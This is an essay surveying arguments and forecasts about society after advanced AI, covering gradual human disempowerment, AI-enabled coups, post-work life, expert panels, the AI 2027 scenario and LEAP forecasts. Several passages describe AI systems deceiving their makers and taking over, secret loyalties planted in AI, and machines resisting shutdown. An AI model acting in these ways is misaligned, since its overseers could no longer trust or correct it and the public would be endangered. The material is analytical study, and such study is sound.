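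Another reply is that people with loyal AI advisers could ask them where events were leading and change course in time. This would help a lot if each person's adviser were as capable as the systems that companies and governments use, but institutions will probably have the best ones. Acting on a warning may also put someone at a disadvantage. A manager whose adviser tells her that automation is weakening everyone's influence may still automate because she expects her competitors to do so.

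Historical evidence only partly supports the argument. Norway has large oil reserves and remains one of the world's most democratic countries, probably because its democracy was well established before it found oil. States also look after pensioners and disabled people whose work they don't need. But pensioners vote, and they have working relatives who care about them. No country has yet experienced what happens when almost nobody's work is needed.

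Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios leave out most of what societies do when threatened. Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that worsens the danger but none that limits it, and Jedlička finds it implausible that society would slide into catastrophe without serious opposition. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of technology as an open door, which people can decide not to walk through.

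Jedlička also thinks people will react both to what AI does and to what they expect from it. If customers believe a bank is failing, they will withdraw their money, and the bank will fail even if it was sound. Fear of advanced AI could similarly cause upheaval before the technology arrives, which he calls a "social singularity". The employees' letter of July 2026 and the pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic support him to some extent, since people slowed the technology partly because of where they thought it was heading.

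But opposition has to succeed, and it relies on the influence that people would be losing. Strikes work because employers need workers. People would be in a much better position to resist while the economy still needed them, so the outcome depends on whether they act early enough. Jedlička shows that more futures are possible than Kulveit and colleagues describe, but he doesn't show that the others are safer. A frightened government, for example, might respond to unrest by automating its police sooner.

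A few people accept that humanity may gradually lose power but think this need not be bad if it happens peacefully and whatever comes next has a good life of its own. The judgment does depend partly on who loses power. As Bales notes, a cruel dictator losing control of society is different from a democratic public losing it. But most people would presumably want to be asked first, and if the loss is gradual, there is no point at which anyone asks them.

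### A small group in control

People could also lose power to other people. In "AI-Enabled Coups", a 2025 report for the research organisation Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that a small group, or even one person, could use AI to take over a country. People who seize power have always needed the cooperation of many others, such as officers, officials and engineers, who can refuse or warn the public. A leader whose AI systems could do all these jobs would need hardly anyone else to cooperate.

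Davidson and colleagues describe three ways this could happen. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to him personally. Someone at an AI company could build secret loyalties into systems that the government later buys. Or a few people could have sole access to AI far better than anyone else's at strategy, weapons design or hacking.

This argument and gradual disempowerment both assume that ordinary people are safer while the powerful need them, and both involve automated security forces. But a coup is planned by people who could be caught, and it aims to leave someone in charge. In gradual disempowerment, even company directors and ministers may find that they can't change course. The technical problem also differs from the one Russell worries about, which is machines that don't do what people want. A coup becomes easier when machines do exactly what one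 person wants.

The remedies can conflict. Limiting advanced AI to a few closely supervised projects would reduce competition, one of the forces behind gradual disempowerment, but it would give the heads of those projects the kind of exclusive access that Davidson and colleagues fear. Wider access would make a coup harder but increase competition. Some safeguards avoid this conflict, such as training AI systems to refuse to help anyone seize power illegally and letting outsiders inspect them for hidden loyalties.

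A coup would be much harder if several companies and countries had AI of similar quality, as they do now. Davidson and colleagues worry most about a period of very rapid progress in which one developer pulls far ahead. Their argument therefore relies on something like Good's intelligence explosion, while gradual disempowerment could happen without one.

### What people would do if nobody needed their work

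Even if people kept control and shared the wealth, they would still have to find something to do. John Maynard Keynes considered this in 1930, in "Economic Possibilities for Our Grandchildren". He predicted that within a hundred years living standards in advanced countries would be four to eight times as high, assuming no major wars and little population growth. People would then have solved the economic problem, which had occupied humanity since its beginnings, and would have to work out how to live well with their freedom.

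Keynes did not think this would be easy. He feared something like a general "nervous breakdown", which he thought he already saw among wealthy housewives with too little to do. He suggested sharing the remaining work in fifteen-hour weeks, because people would need some work to be content. He expected those who had cultivated "the art of life itself" to manage best, and hoped that people would come to see the love of money as a rather disgusting illness.

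Incomes in Britain and the United States have grown about as much as Keynes predicted, but full-time employees there still work more than twice the fifteen hours a week he predicted. He had acknowledged that people want some things only to feel superior to others, and that such wants may have no limit, but he seems to have underestimated how much this would matter. His mistake suggests that people won't necessarily stop working once they can afford to, but general-purpose AI could force them to stop.

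In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), the philosopher John Danaher welcomes the end of jobs. He thinks most jobs are bad for people and getting worse, because they put workers under their employers' power, pay unfairly and take up too much of life. He worries more about automation outside work. If machines also do the science, cure the sick and settle moral and political problems, people will no longer be responsible for anything important that happens. They might become passive recipients of the benefits.

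Danaher considers merging people with machines so that they can keep up, but prefers what he calls a virtual utopia, built largely around games. He draws on the philosopher Bernard Suits, who defined playing a game as a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. A golfer could carry the ball to the hole by hand, but then she wouldn't be playing golf. A machine that plays better doesn't take away her achievement, and chess has remained popular since a computer beat the world champion in 1997. To the objection that a life of games would be trivial, Danaher replies that players can still develop skills, friendships and virtues, and that people already live much of their lives by rules they have made up.

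Nick Bostrom goes further in *Deep Utopia* (2024), which imagines a world where technology can do anything that is physically possible. In that world, many leisure activities would lose their point, as would jobs. People exercise partly to stay healthy, but a pill could keep them fit. They look after their children partly because the children need it, but a robot might do it better. Bostrom calls this deep redundancy. People might have almost nothing useful left to do, unlike retired people today, who still have plenty.

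He thinks such people could still have very good lives. They could enjoy great pleasure and rich experiences, do things for their own sake and set themselves artificial goals. Some purposes that aren't artificial might also survive because only a particular person can fulfil them, such as keeping a promise to be somewhere in person.

The three writers disagree partly because they imagine different amounts of automation. Keynes imagines people who still work a little, Danaher imagines people who no longer help solve the world's problems, and Bostrom imagines people who have almost no practical reason to do anything. All three say much less about who would own the machines or why the owners would support everyone else, so their utopias depend on society having already avoided the outcomes that Kulveit and Davidson describe.

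*Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026) reviewed research in psychology, sociology and economics and found three factors that influence how people fare without a job. The first is whether they chose to stop working and how much control they keep over their lives. The second is whether they can get the less obvious benefits of work elsewhere, for example from volunteering or hobbies. The third is their social setting, including attitudes to people without jobs and the strength of the safety net.

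On this evidence, Keynes was wrong to treat idleness itself as the danger. Someone who retires at 60 has as much free time as someone laid off at 60, but only the retiree chose to stop working. Mass automation would resemble a layoff in that respect, but it might also resemble retirement, because people feel less shame about not working when few of their neighbours work either. Past research can't show which effect would be stronger, because it comes from societies that still needed most adults to work. It also provides little evidence about Bostrom's deep redundancy, which nobody has experienced.

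### Where a recent technical paper leaves these questions

*From AGI to ASI* largely assumes that AI research will succeed and considers what comes next. Genewein and colleagues, who include DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, define AGI as a system about as capable as the median person at most mental tasks. They define artificial superintelligence (ASI) as a system that would at least reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years. They believe the possibility of reaching ASI within a decade or two "cannot easily be dismissed".

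They also calculate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task could fall by a factor of at least four each year. At that rate, a task that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years. They expect much of the mental work that AI can already do to become a cheap commodity, which would affect jobs, education and politics even if the best systems stopped improving.

Yet they say that the social effects of advanced AI are "poorly understood" and leave them outside their paper's scope. They also set aside the question of how thriving humans would fit into a world of AI societies, although they call it more important and more difficult than the technical questions about those societies. They assume that researchers will have solved the safety problem well enough, which they admit is not a light assumption.

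Their research agenda contains 42 questions, mostly about computing power, forecasting, tests and the theory of intelligence. Only one is mainly about AI's economic effects on people. It is about a possible shift from labour to capital and how that would affect human "empowerment", which is the subject of Kulveit and colleagues' whole paper.

This choice is defensible, since Genewein and colleagues set out to write about technology, referred readers to economists and to Chan and colleagues, and called for much more work on social effects. Russell could no longer say that such authors fail to consider what happens if they succeed. But their paper leaves most of his question to other people, as we would expect from the division of moral labour.

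### From a mechanism to a probability

Arguments of this kind can show how something could happen. Russell shows that a machine could resist being switched off without hating anyone, and Kulveit and colleagues show that obedient machines would not be enough to keep people in charge. These results rule out some easy reassurances, but they don't establish how likely either outcome is.

Kulveit and colleagues build their case from six main claims. If each has a 90% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all six are true is 53%. If each has a 70% chance, the figure is 12%. Two sensible readers could disagree about whether each claim deserves 90% or 70%, and they would have no experiment to settle it. Multiplying the probabilities can also understate the danger, because people might lose influence by a route that doesn't require all six claims. Kulveit and colleagues give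 no probability of their own, but they quote an estimate of 50% from another researcher, Andrew Critch.

Russell was less cautious when he wrote that the standard model makes the loss of control "almost inevitable". His argument supports that conclusion only if machines are far more capable than people, pursue a fixed objective and act freely in the world. How often such machines will be built and released depends on engineers, companies and governments.

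*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) simulates institutions that keep reacting to visible crises and hand more and more decisions to AI. In the simulation, people's loss of the ability to govern becomes irreversible after 15 to 20 years, or after 25 to 35 years with standard safeguards. These numbers follow from Sahoo's assumptions and can't be tested as forecasts, because there is no past case of government by AI to check them against.

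Researchers could already test some of the steps in these arguments. They could examine whether governments become less responsive to voters as taxes on wages make up a smaller share of revenue, and whether soldiers' refusals have stopped coups. They could also measure how often AI systems resist being switched off when resisting would help them finish a task.

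## Expert panels, scenarios and forecasts

Some people who study advanced AI have tried to find out what a group of experts can agree on. Others have written out what might happen year by year, or estimated the probabilities that the arguments about control and power leave out. Suppose a government wants to know whether AI will reduce the number of office jobs by 2035. An expert panel would review the evidence and publish a statement its members can accept, perhaps that some jobs are at risk and the overall effect is uncertain. A scenario would describe one consistent course of events, in which a bank closes its accounts department in 2029 and its rivals follow. A forecaster would estimate a probability, such as a 30% chance that there will be fewer office jobs in 2035 than there are now.

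The forecast is the easiest of the three to check afterwards. A common measure, the Brier score, is the squared gap between the stated probability and the result (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). A forecaster who gives office jobs a 70% chance of holding up scores 0.3² = 0.09 if they do and 0.7² = 0.49 if they fall. Lower is better, and someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25. The panel's statement is consistent with either result, and the scenario's author could reply that the story was only meant to show what might happen.

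### Panels

Eric Horvitz, who had set up the AAAI's panel of 2008–09, later founded the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence. Stanford University launched the study in December 2014 to assess AI's influence on society at intervals for a century. According to *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence* (2018), the first report, "Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030", covers eight areas of city life that AI was already starting to affect, including transport, health care and employment.

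The 2016 panel kept to specialised AI because it considered general intelligence much further off. It thought it was time to debate how people should share AI's economic gains. But it said little about what would happen if the field reached its goal, beyond the remark about superhuman robots that Russell later attacked as denial.

Michael Littman and colleagues wrote the study's second report, "Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms", in 2021. They considered the prospects for more general AI mainly as a research problem. They stressed the dangers of disinformation, unfair automated decisions and treating AI as the cure for every social problem, and thought AI had not yet had large effects on the economy as a whole. ChatGPT came out the following year, so both reports are now mainly useful as a record of what well-informed researchers thought worth discussing at the time.

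The largest current panel produced the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), published in February. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, chairs the project, and more than thirty countries and international bodies support it. The report is about "general-purpose AI", but it uses the term differently from Russell, to mean any system that can do a wide variety of tasks. This includes the chatbots people already use, so the report does not assume success.

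Bengio and colleagues group the risks into misuse, malfunctions (including loss of control) and effects on society. The effects on society include disruption of the labour market and the possibility that people who rely on AI will get worse at thinking and deciding for themselves. They consider it plausible that AI progress up to 2030 will slow down, continue steadily or accelerate dramatically. They don't recommend particular policies.

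The contributors include Russell, Acemoglu and Dietterich, and also Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, who wrote about AI-enabled coups. People with such different views can agree on what today's evidence shows much more easily than on what life will be like in 2045. This range of views gives the report authority with governments, but it is also one reason such a panel is unlikely to say much about a world after success.

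### Three accounts of the coming years

Five writers led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published *AI 2027* in April 2025. Their scenario follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, which uses its AI systems to speed up its own research. By March 2027 it has a system that programs better than any person, and by September it has one that does AI research better than any person. Staff then find signs that the newest system has been deceiving them, and a small committee has to decide whether to carry on.

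The scenario has two endings. In one, OpenBrain carries on because China is close behind, its AI gains the government's trust, and in 2030 the AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons. In the other, the company returns to a weaker system whose reasoning people can read, and builds more capable systems from there. Humanity survives and grows rich, but the committee controls superintelligence. Kokotajlo and his co-authors did not present the second ending as a recommendation.

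Dario Amodei's essay "Machines of Loving Grace", from October 2024, begins roughly where *AI 2027* stops. He supposes that a data centre holds the equivalent of a country of geniuses and asks what they could do in five to ten years. He thinks they could make 50 to 100 years' worth of progress in biology, including cures for most diseases and perhaps a doubling of the human lifespan. He doesn't expect everything to happen at once, because cells take time to grow and clinical trials need patients. He mostly leaves out the risks because he wants to show what people stand to gain by avoiding them.

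Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, published "AI as Normal Technology" in the same month as *AI 2027*. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so they aren't calling AI trivial. The table compares the three accounts.

| | *AI 2027* | "Machines of Loving Grace" | "AI as Normal Technology" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | From superhuman programmer to superintelligence in about a year | Up to a century of biology in 5–10 years | Decades, as with electricity |
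| Who holds power | One company and the US government, then the AI or a small committee | Democracies, if they stay ahead of autocracies | People and existing institutions |
| Work | Programmers lose jobs first, then most people, with state support | People stay useful for a while, then the economy needs a new basis | More and more jobs consist of directing and checking AI |
| What could go wrong | The AI deceives its makers, or a few people rule | Autocracies get ahead, and poor countries miss the benefits | Accidents, misuse, inequality, concentrated power |

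### The case for slow change

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into useful products, and spreading those products through the economy. An AI company can improve a model in months, but a hospital or a court can change only as fast as its staff, budget and the law allow. When factory owners first bought electric motors, many put one large motor where the steam engine had been and gained little. The big gains came decades later, after owners had redesigned their buildings and retrained their workers around many small motors.

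High test scores, they argue, are a poor guide to how soon a system will be useful. A model may pass the bar examination, but lawyers don't spend their days answering examination questions. Where mistakes are dangerous, organisations have good reason to go slowly. A widely used tool for predicting sepsis, for instance, missed about two thirds of cases when outside researchers tested it. Developers of self-driving cars had to gather experience on real roads gradually, because learning by causing crashes was unacceptable.

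Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish what a machine can do from how much power it has. A very capable system can do only limited damage without access to bank accounts or weapons, and engineers already know how to restrict, monitor and shut down other dangerous machinery. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep control of AI with these methods even if nobody can guarantee that a model has good aims. They would rather make society better able to absorb attacks and accidents than confine AI to a few companies, which would leave everyone dependent on those companies' safeguards.

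In a later essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that AGI is not a milestone. Everyone could see when the first atomic bomb had worked, but a system could meet some definition of AGI and change nothing in most workplaces that year. Russell doesn't expect a single moment of success either. If they are right, "What if we succeed?" becomes a long series of smaller questions about particular uses, and people will have time to correct bad answers.

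The evidence that AI has sped up coding far more than the release of finished software supports Narayanan and Kapoor. But AI reaches its users more easily than electricity did, since using a chatbot doesn't require rewiring a building. The more serious objection is that slow adoption in places like hospitals would not stop AI companies from using their own models for research. In *AI 2027*, the most important user is the AI company OpenBrain, which can do this without getting a regulator's approval or retraining nurses. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that AI research has its own bottlenecks, such as costly experiments, and that more results do not always mean faster progress.

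In November 2025 they and some of the *AI 2027* authors published a list of points they agreed on. Both sides thought that AI was a normal technology for now, and would stop being one if somebody built and deployed a strong form of AGI in the near future. So they disagree mostly about whether that will happen, and less about what it would mean.

### Trying to describe a good outcome

Two years before he complained that the literature seldom considered life after success, Russell had organised an attempt to describe it. He explained in *The secret to designing a positive future with AI* (Russell, 2020) that the starting hypothesis was that AI would eventually do the great majority of what people now call work. He feared that life might resemble a cruise, with humans as passengers, and thought that people had paid less attention to designing a good outcome than to describing painful ones.

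The workshops began in April 2020 under the World Economic Forum's Global AI Council. Open Philanthropy paid for them, according to *Professor Stuart Russell and Caroline Jeanmaire Organize Virtual Workshop* (2020), a notice from CHAI, Russell's research centre. More than 150 people took part, including economists such as Acemoglu and science-fiction writers such as Ken Liu. Russell and Susskind (2021) reported in *6 positive AI visions for the future of work* that the participants split into two camps. One welcomed the end of traditional work and usually supported a universal basic income. The other saw a basic income as an admission of failure because it implies that most people will have nothing of economic value to offer.

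People in the second camp expected jobs in therapy, tutoring, coaching and community-building, where customers need or prefer a human. Russell and Susskind pointed out that such jobs would create real value only if people became much better at them, and that education and science are weak in this area.

The participants produced six visions. Catenacci (2022), in *Positive AI Economic Futures*, summarised the main difficulty with each.

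| Vision | Main difficulty |
|---|---|
| Everyone shares in a world economy ten times as large | A few billionaires may own nearly everything |
| Companies develop AI for human benefit, without excessive power | Digital markets tend to favour a few giants |
| Workers retrain and move into new occupations | Those who lose jobs are often least able to take new ones |
| Society chooses AI that assists workers over AI that replaces them | Taxes currently favour automation |
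| Machines do the dull and dangerous work, and jobs improve | AI may make jobs worse through surveillance and targets |
| People live on a basic income and do meaningful unpaid things | Many may find life without work empty |

The participants found it much easier to name a desirable feature of the future than to describe a whole society. Three of the six visions keep most people in jobs, which partly departs from the hypothesis that machines would do nearly all the work. Only the last is fully consistent with it. Russell and Susskind admitted that none of the visions was unambiguously achievable or desirable, and that there was no agreement on which future to aim for. The World Economic Forum's newer scenarios are less ambitious. *Here are four ways AI and talent trends could reshape jobs* (2026) introduces four futures that extend only to 2030, along with a survey in which more than half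 of executives expected AI to displace jobs and 24% expected it to create them.

Entrants to the Future of Life Institute's *Worldbuilding competition*, which offered prizes of up to $100,000, had to describe the world of 2045 on the assumption that AGI had existed for at least five years. They wrote a timeline with two events and one statistic for every year from 2022, two stories about an ordinary day, and answers to set questions, including one about how their world had kept AGI safe. They also had to assume that the United States, the European Union and China had kept an uneasy balance of power, that no major war or other global catastrophe had occurred, and that the future looked bright.

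The contest drew 144 teams from 44 countries, so many people were able to describe such a world in detail. But one entrant said on *Imagine a World*, the Future of Life Institute's podcast about the entries, that it was "extremely contrived" for AGI to arrive even as fast as in the entrant's own story and for people to handle it well. The entrant thought humanity would probably survive, but because AGI would arrive much more slowly.

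Seven academics from Cambridge won a second prize with "Core Central", in which one central AGI system does much of the governing. The Future of Life Institute, introducing their episode, asked whether this would lead to a world beyond nation states and whether anyone would want that. The contest's rules already guaranteed peace between the United States and China, so a team could describe such a system without explaining why either country would submit to it.

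RAND (2025) describes backcasting, a method that focuses on the missing steps between the present and an imagined future. Participants imagine that they already live in a future they want and work backwards to the events that led there. At a workshop in June 2024, RAND and the Long Run Institute combined backcasting with the study of history, so that participants could compare their imagined steps with how earlier societies had changed.

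### A panel that gives probabilities

The Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) about once a month since June 2025 and plans to continue through 2028. According to *Introducing LEAP*, the experts include 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. The institute puts the same questions to 60 "superforecasters", who did unusually well in earlier forecasting tournaments, and to about 1,400 members of the public.

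*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026. The institute defined AGI as a system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the experts' median date is 2050, with a one in four chance of 2039 or earlier. The superforecasters' median date is 2047.

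Many of the panel's questions are about society. In the same survey, 73% of experts expected AI to make Americans better at solving problems over the next twenty years, but 68% expected it to make them worse at forming meaningful relationships. In an earlier round, the median expert predicted that 30% of adults would use AI for companionship every day by 2040, up from 6% in 2025.

In the summer of 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a question close to Russell's. It asked for forecasts under slow progress, in which AI in 2030 is a capable assistant, and under rapid progress, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The table combines median expert answers from the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) and *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*.

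| | Recent level | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria, 2050 | 2.5 million | 1.65 million | 0.5 million |
| US life expectancy, 2100 | 79 | 85 | 95 |
| US cybercrime losses reported to the FBI, 2031 | $21 billion | $46 billion | $70 billion |
| Chance by 2100 of an AI-related catastrophe that kills over 10% of humanity | – | 2% | 10% |

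If AI advanced rapidly, the median expert also saw a roughly 25% chance that two of today's eight largest democracies would become authoritarian by 2040. Advanced economies would grow by 5% a year in 2050, compared with about 2% recently, while poorer countries would gain little extra growth. Some panelists feared that AI and robots would bring manufacturing back to rich countries and deprive poorer ones of their usual route out of poverty. Global life satisfaction, now 5.44 on a scale from 0 to 10, would hardly change however fast AI advanced.

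These are modest numbers for a world in which machines outdo the best humans by 2030. Amodei hoped for a far longer human lifespan and for growth of 20% a year in poor countries. In Korinek and Suh's AGI scenarios, output eventually grows by 18% a year. The experts may expect laws, factories and habits to hold AI back, as Narayanan and Kapoor do. They may also have found it hard to take the premise seriously and stayed close to familiar trends. Still, the median expert saw a one in ten chance that growth would reach at least 10%.

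Nobody will be able to check all these answers. The forecasts that assume rapid progress cannot be tested if progress is slow, and few of the panelists will be alive in 2100.

The wording of such questions can also mislead the people who report the answers. The institute first announced that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030, but it had asked what percentage of the panel would choose "rapid" as the best description of 2030. A predicted share can't be read as a probability, since a pollster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may think her 90% likely to win. Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum spotted the mistake, and the institute corrected its report.

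### How earlier forecasts fared

Experts have recently tended to underestimate how well AI will do on technical tests. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts to predict the length of software task, measured by the time a human expert needs, that AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. The median forecast was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours.

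In 2025, only 23% of the panel's experts expected AI to master FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2030. In September 2026, QbitAI's "The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!" reported that the group behind the test had declared its hardest tier saturated. The institute acknowledged in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) that recent results suggested the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

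Forecasters have erred in both directions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that forecasters had overshot on one benchmark, but concluded that this gave them little reason to change their views. The milestone predictions in AI Impacts' 2016 survey had a Brier score of about 0.21, slightly better than assigning 50% to every prediction, and would have scored worse if respondents had made all their dates much earlier or much later. Company leaders have sometimes been far too optimistic. In December 2024 Elon Musk thought it increasingly likely that AI would exceed any single person's intelligence by the end of 2025, and the following spring the LEAP panel still put AGI decades away.

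Kokotajlo and his colleagues checked their own *AI 2027* predictions for 2025. They found that most of the qualitative ones were on schedule, but that the measurable quantities had moved at about 65% of the predicted speed. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) raises the speed estimate to between 70% and 90%. In the scenario, AI takes over programming 23 months after *AI 2027* was published. At 70% to 90% of that pace, it would do so between about May and December 2027.

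They deserve credit for making predictions specific enough to grade and then publishing the results. But they chose which predictions to count and how to weigh them, and outsiders might have graded more strictly. So far they have also checked only the easy predictions, such as those about test scores, revenue and computing power. The part most readers remember, in which an AI deceives its makers and takes over a government, is set at a date that has not come yet.

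Forecasts of when AGI will arrive keep changing. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) describes how Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland pushed their dates back during 2025 and brought them forward again in 2026. Superforecasters in a 2022 tournament put the chance of AGI by 2050 at about 20%. The LEAP superforecasters' answers in 2026 imply roughly 40%, although the definitions differ. Forecasters should revise their estimates when the evidence changes, but a government that tied its plans to any one of these dates would have had to revise them several times.

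### After the arrival

A panel is most useful to a minister who has to defend a decision next year, because people who otherwise disagree have endorsed its statements. Forecasts are better for finding out whose judgement to trust and whether opinion is shifting. A scenario is a poor guide to what will happen, since every added detail makes the whole story less likely, but it can reveal a problem that a list of risks would hide. For example, even the happy ending of *AI 2027* leaves a handful of people in charge of everyone else.

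The scenarios cover the arrival of advanced AI in more detail than the decades after it. *AI 2027* goes almost month by month to the end of 2027 and then covers later years in a few pages. It could base the early part on existing chips, companies and governments, but it had nothing comparable for the 2030s. Amodei starts after the arrival and describes medicine in detail, but on work he admits that the present economic system may stop making sense and that he doesn't know what should replace it. Narayanan and Kapoor look decades ahead, but they can do this because they expect no sharp break with the present.

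The forecasts extend furthest into the future, but mostly for things that somebody already measures, such as deaths and economic growth. Nobody publishes a yearly figure for how much say people have over a government that no longer needs their work, so it is hard to write a forecasting question about it. The workshops covered life after work, but they ended with six partial visions and no agreement on which to pursue. The contest's requirement to give events and statistics for every year would help here. A team could begin with machines already doing nearly all the work and describe the next thirty years, stating for each year who owns the machines, who pays for everyone else, and what the owners would lose by stopping the payments.
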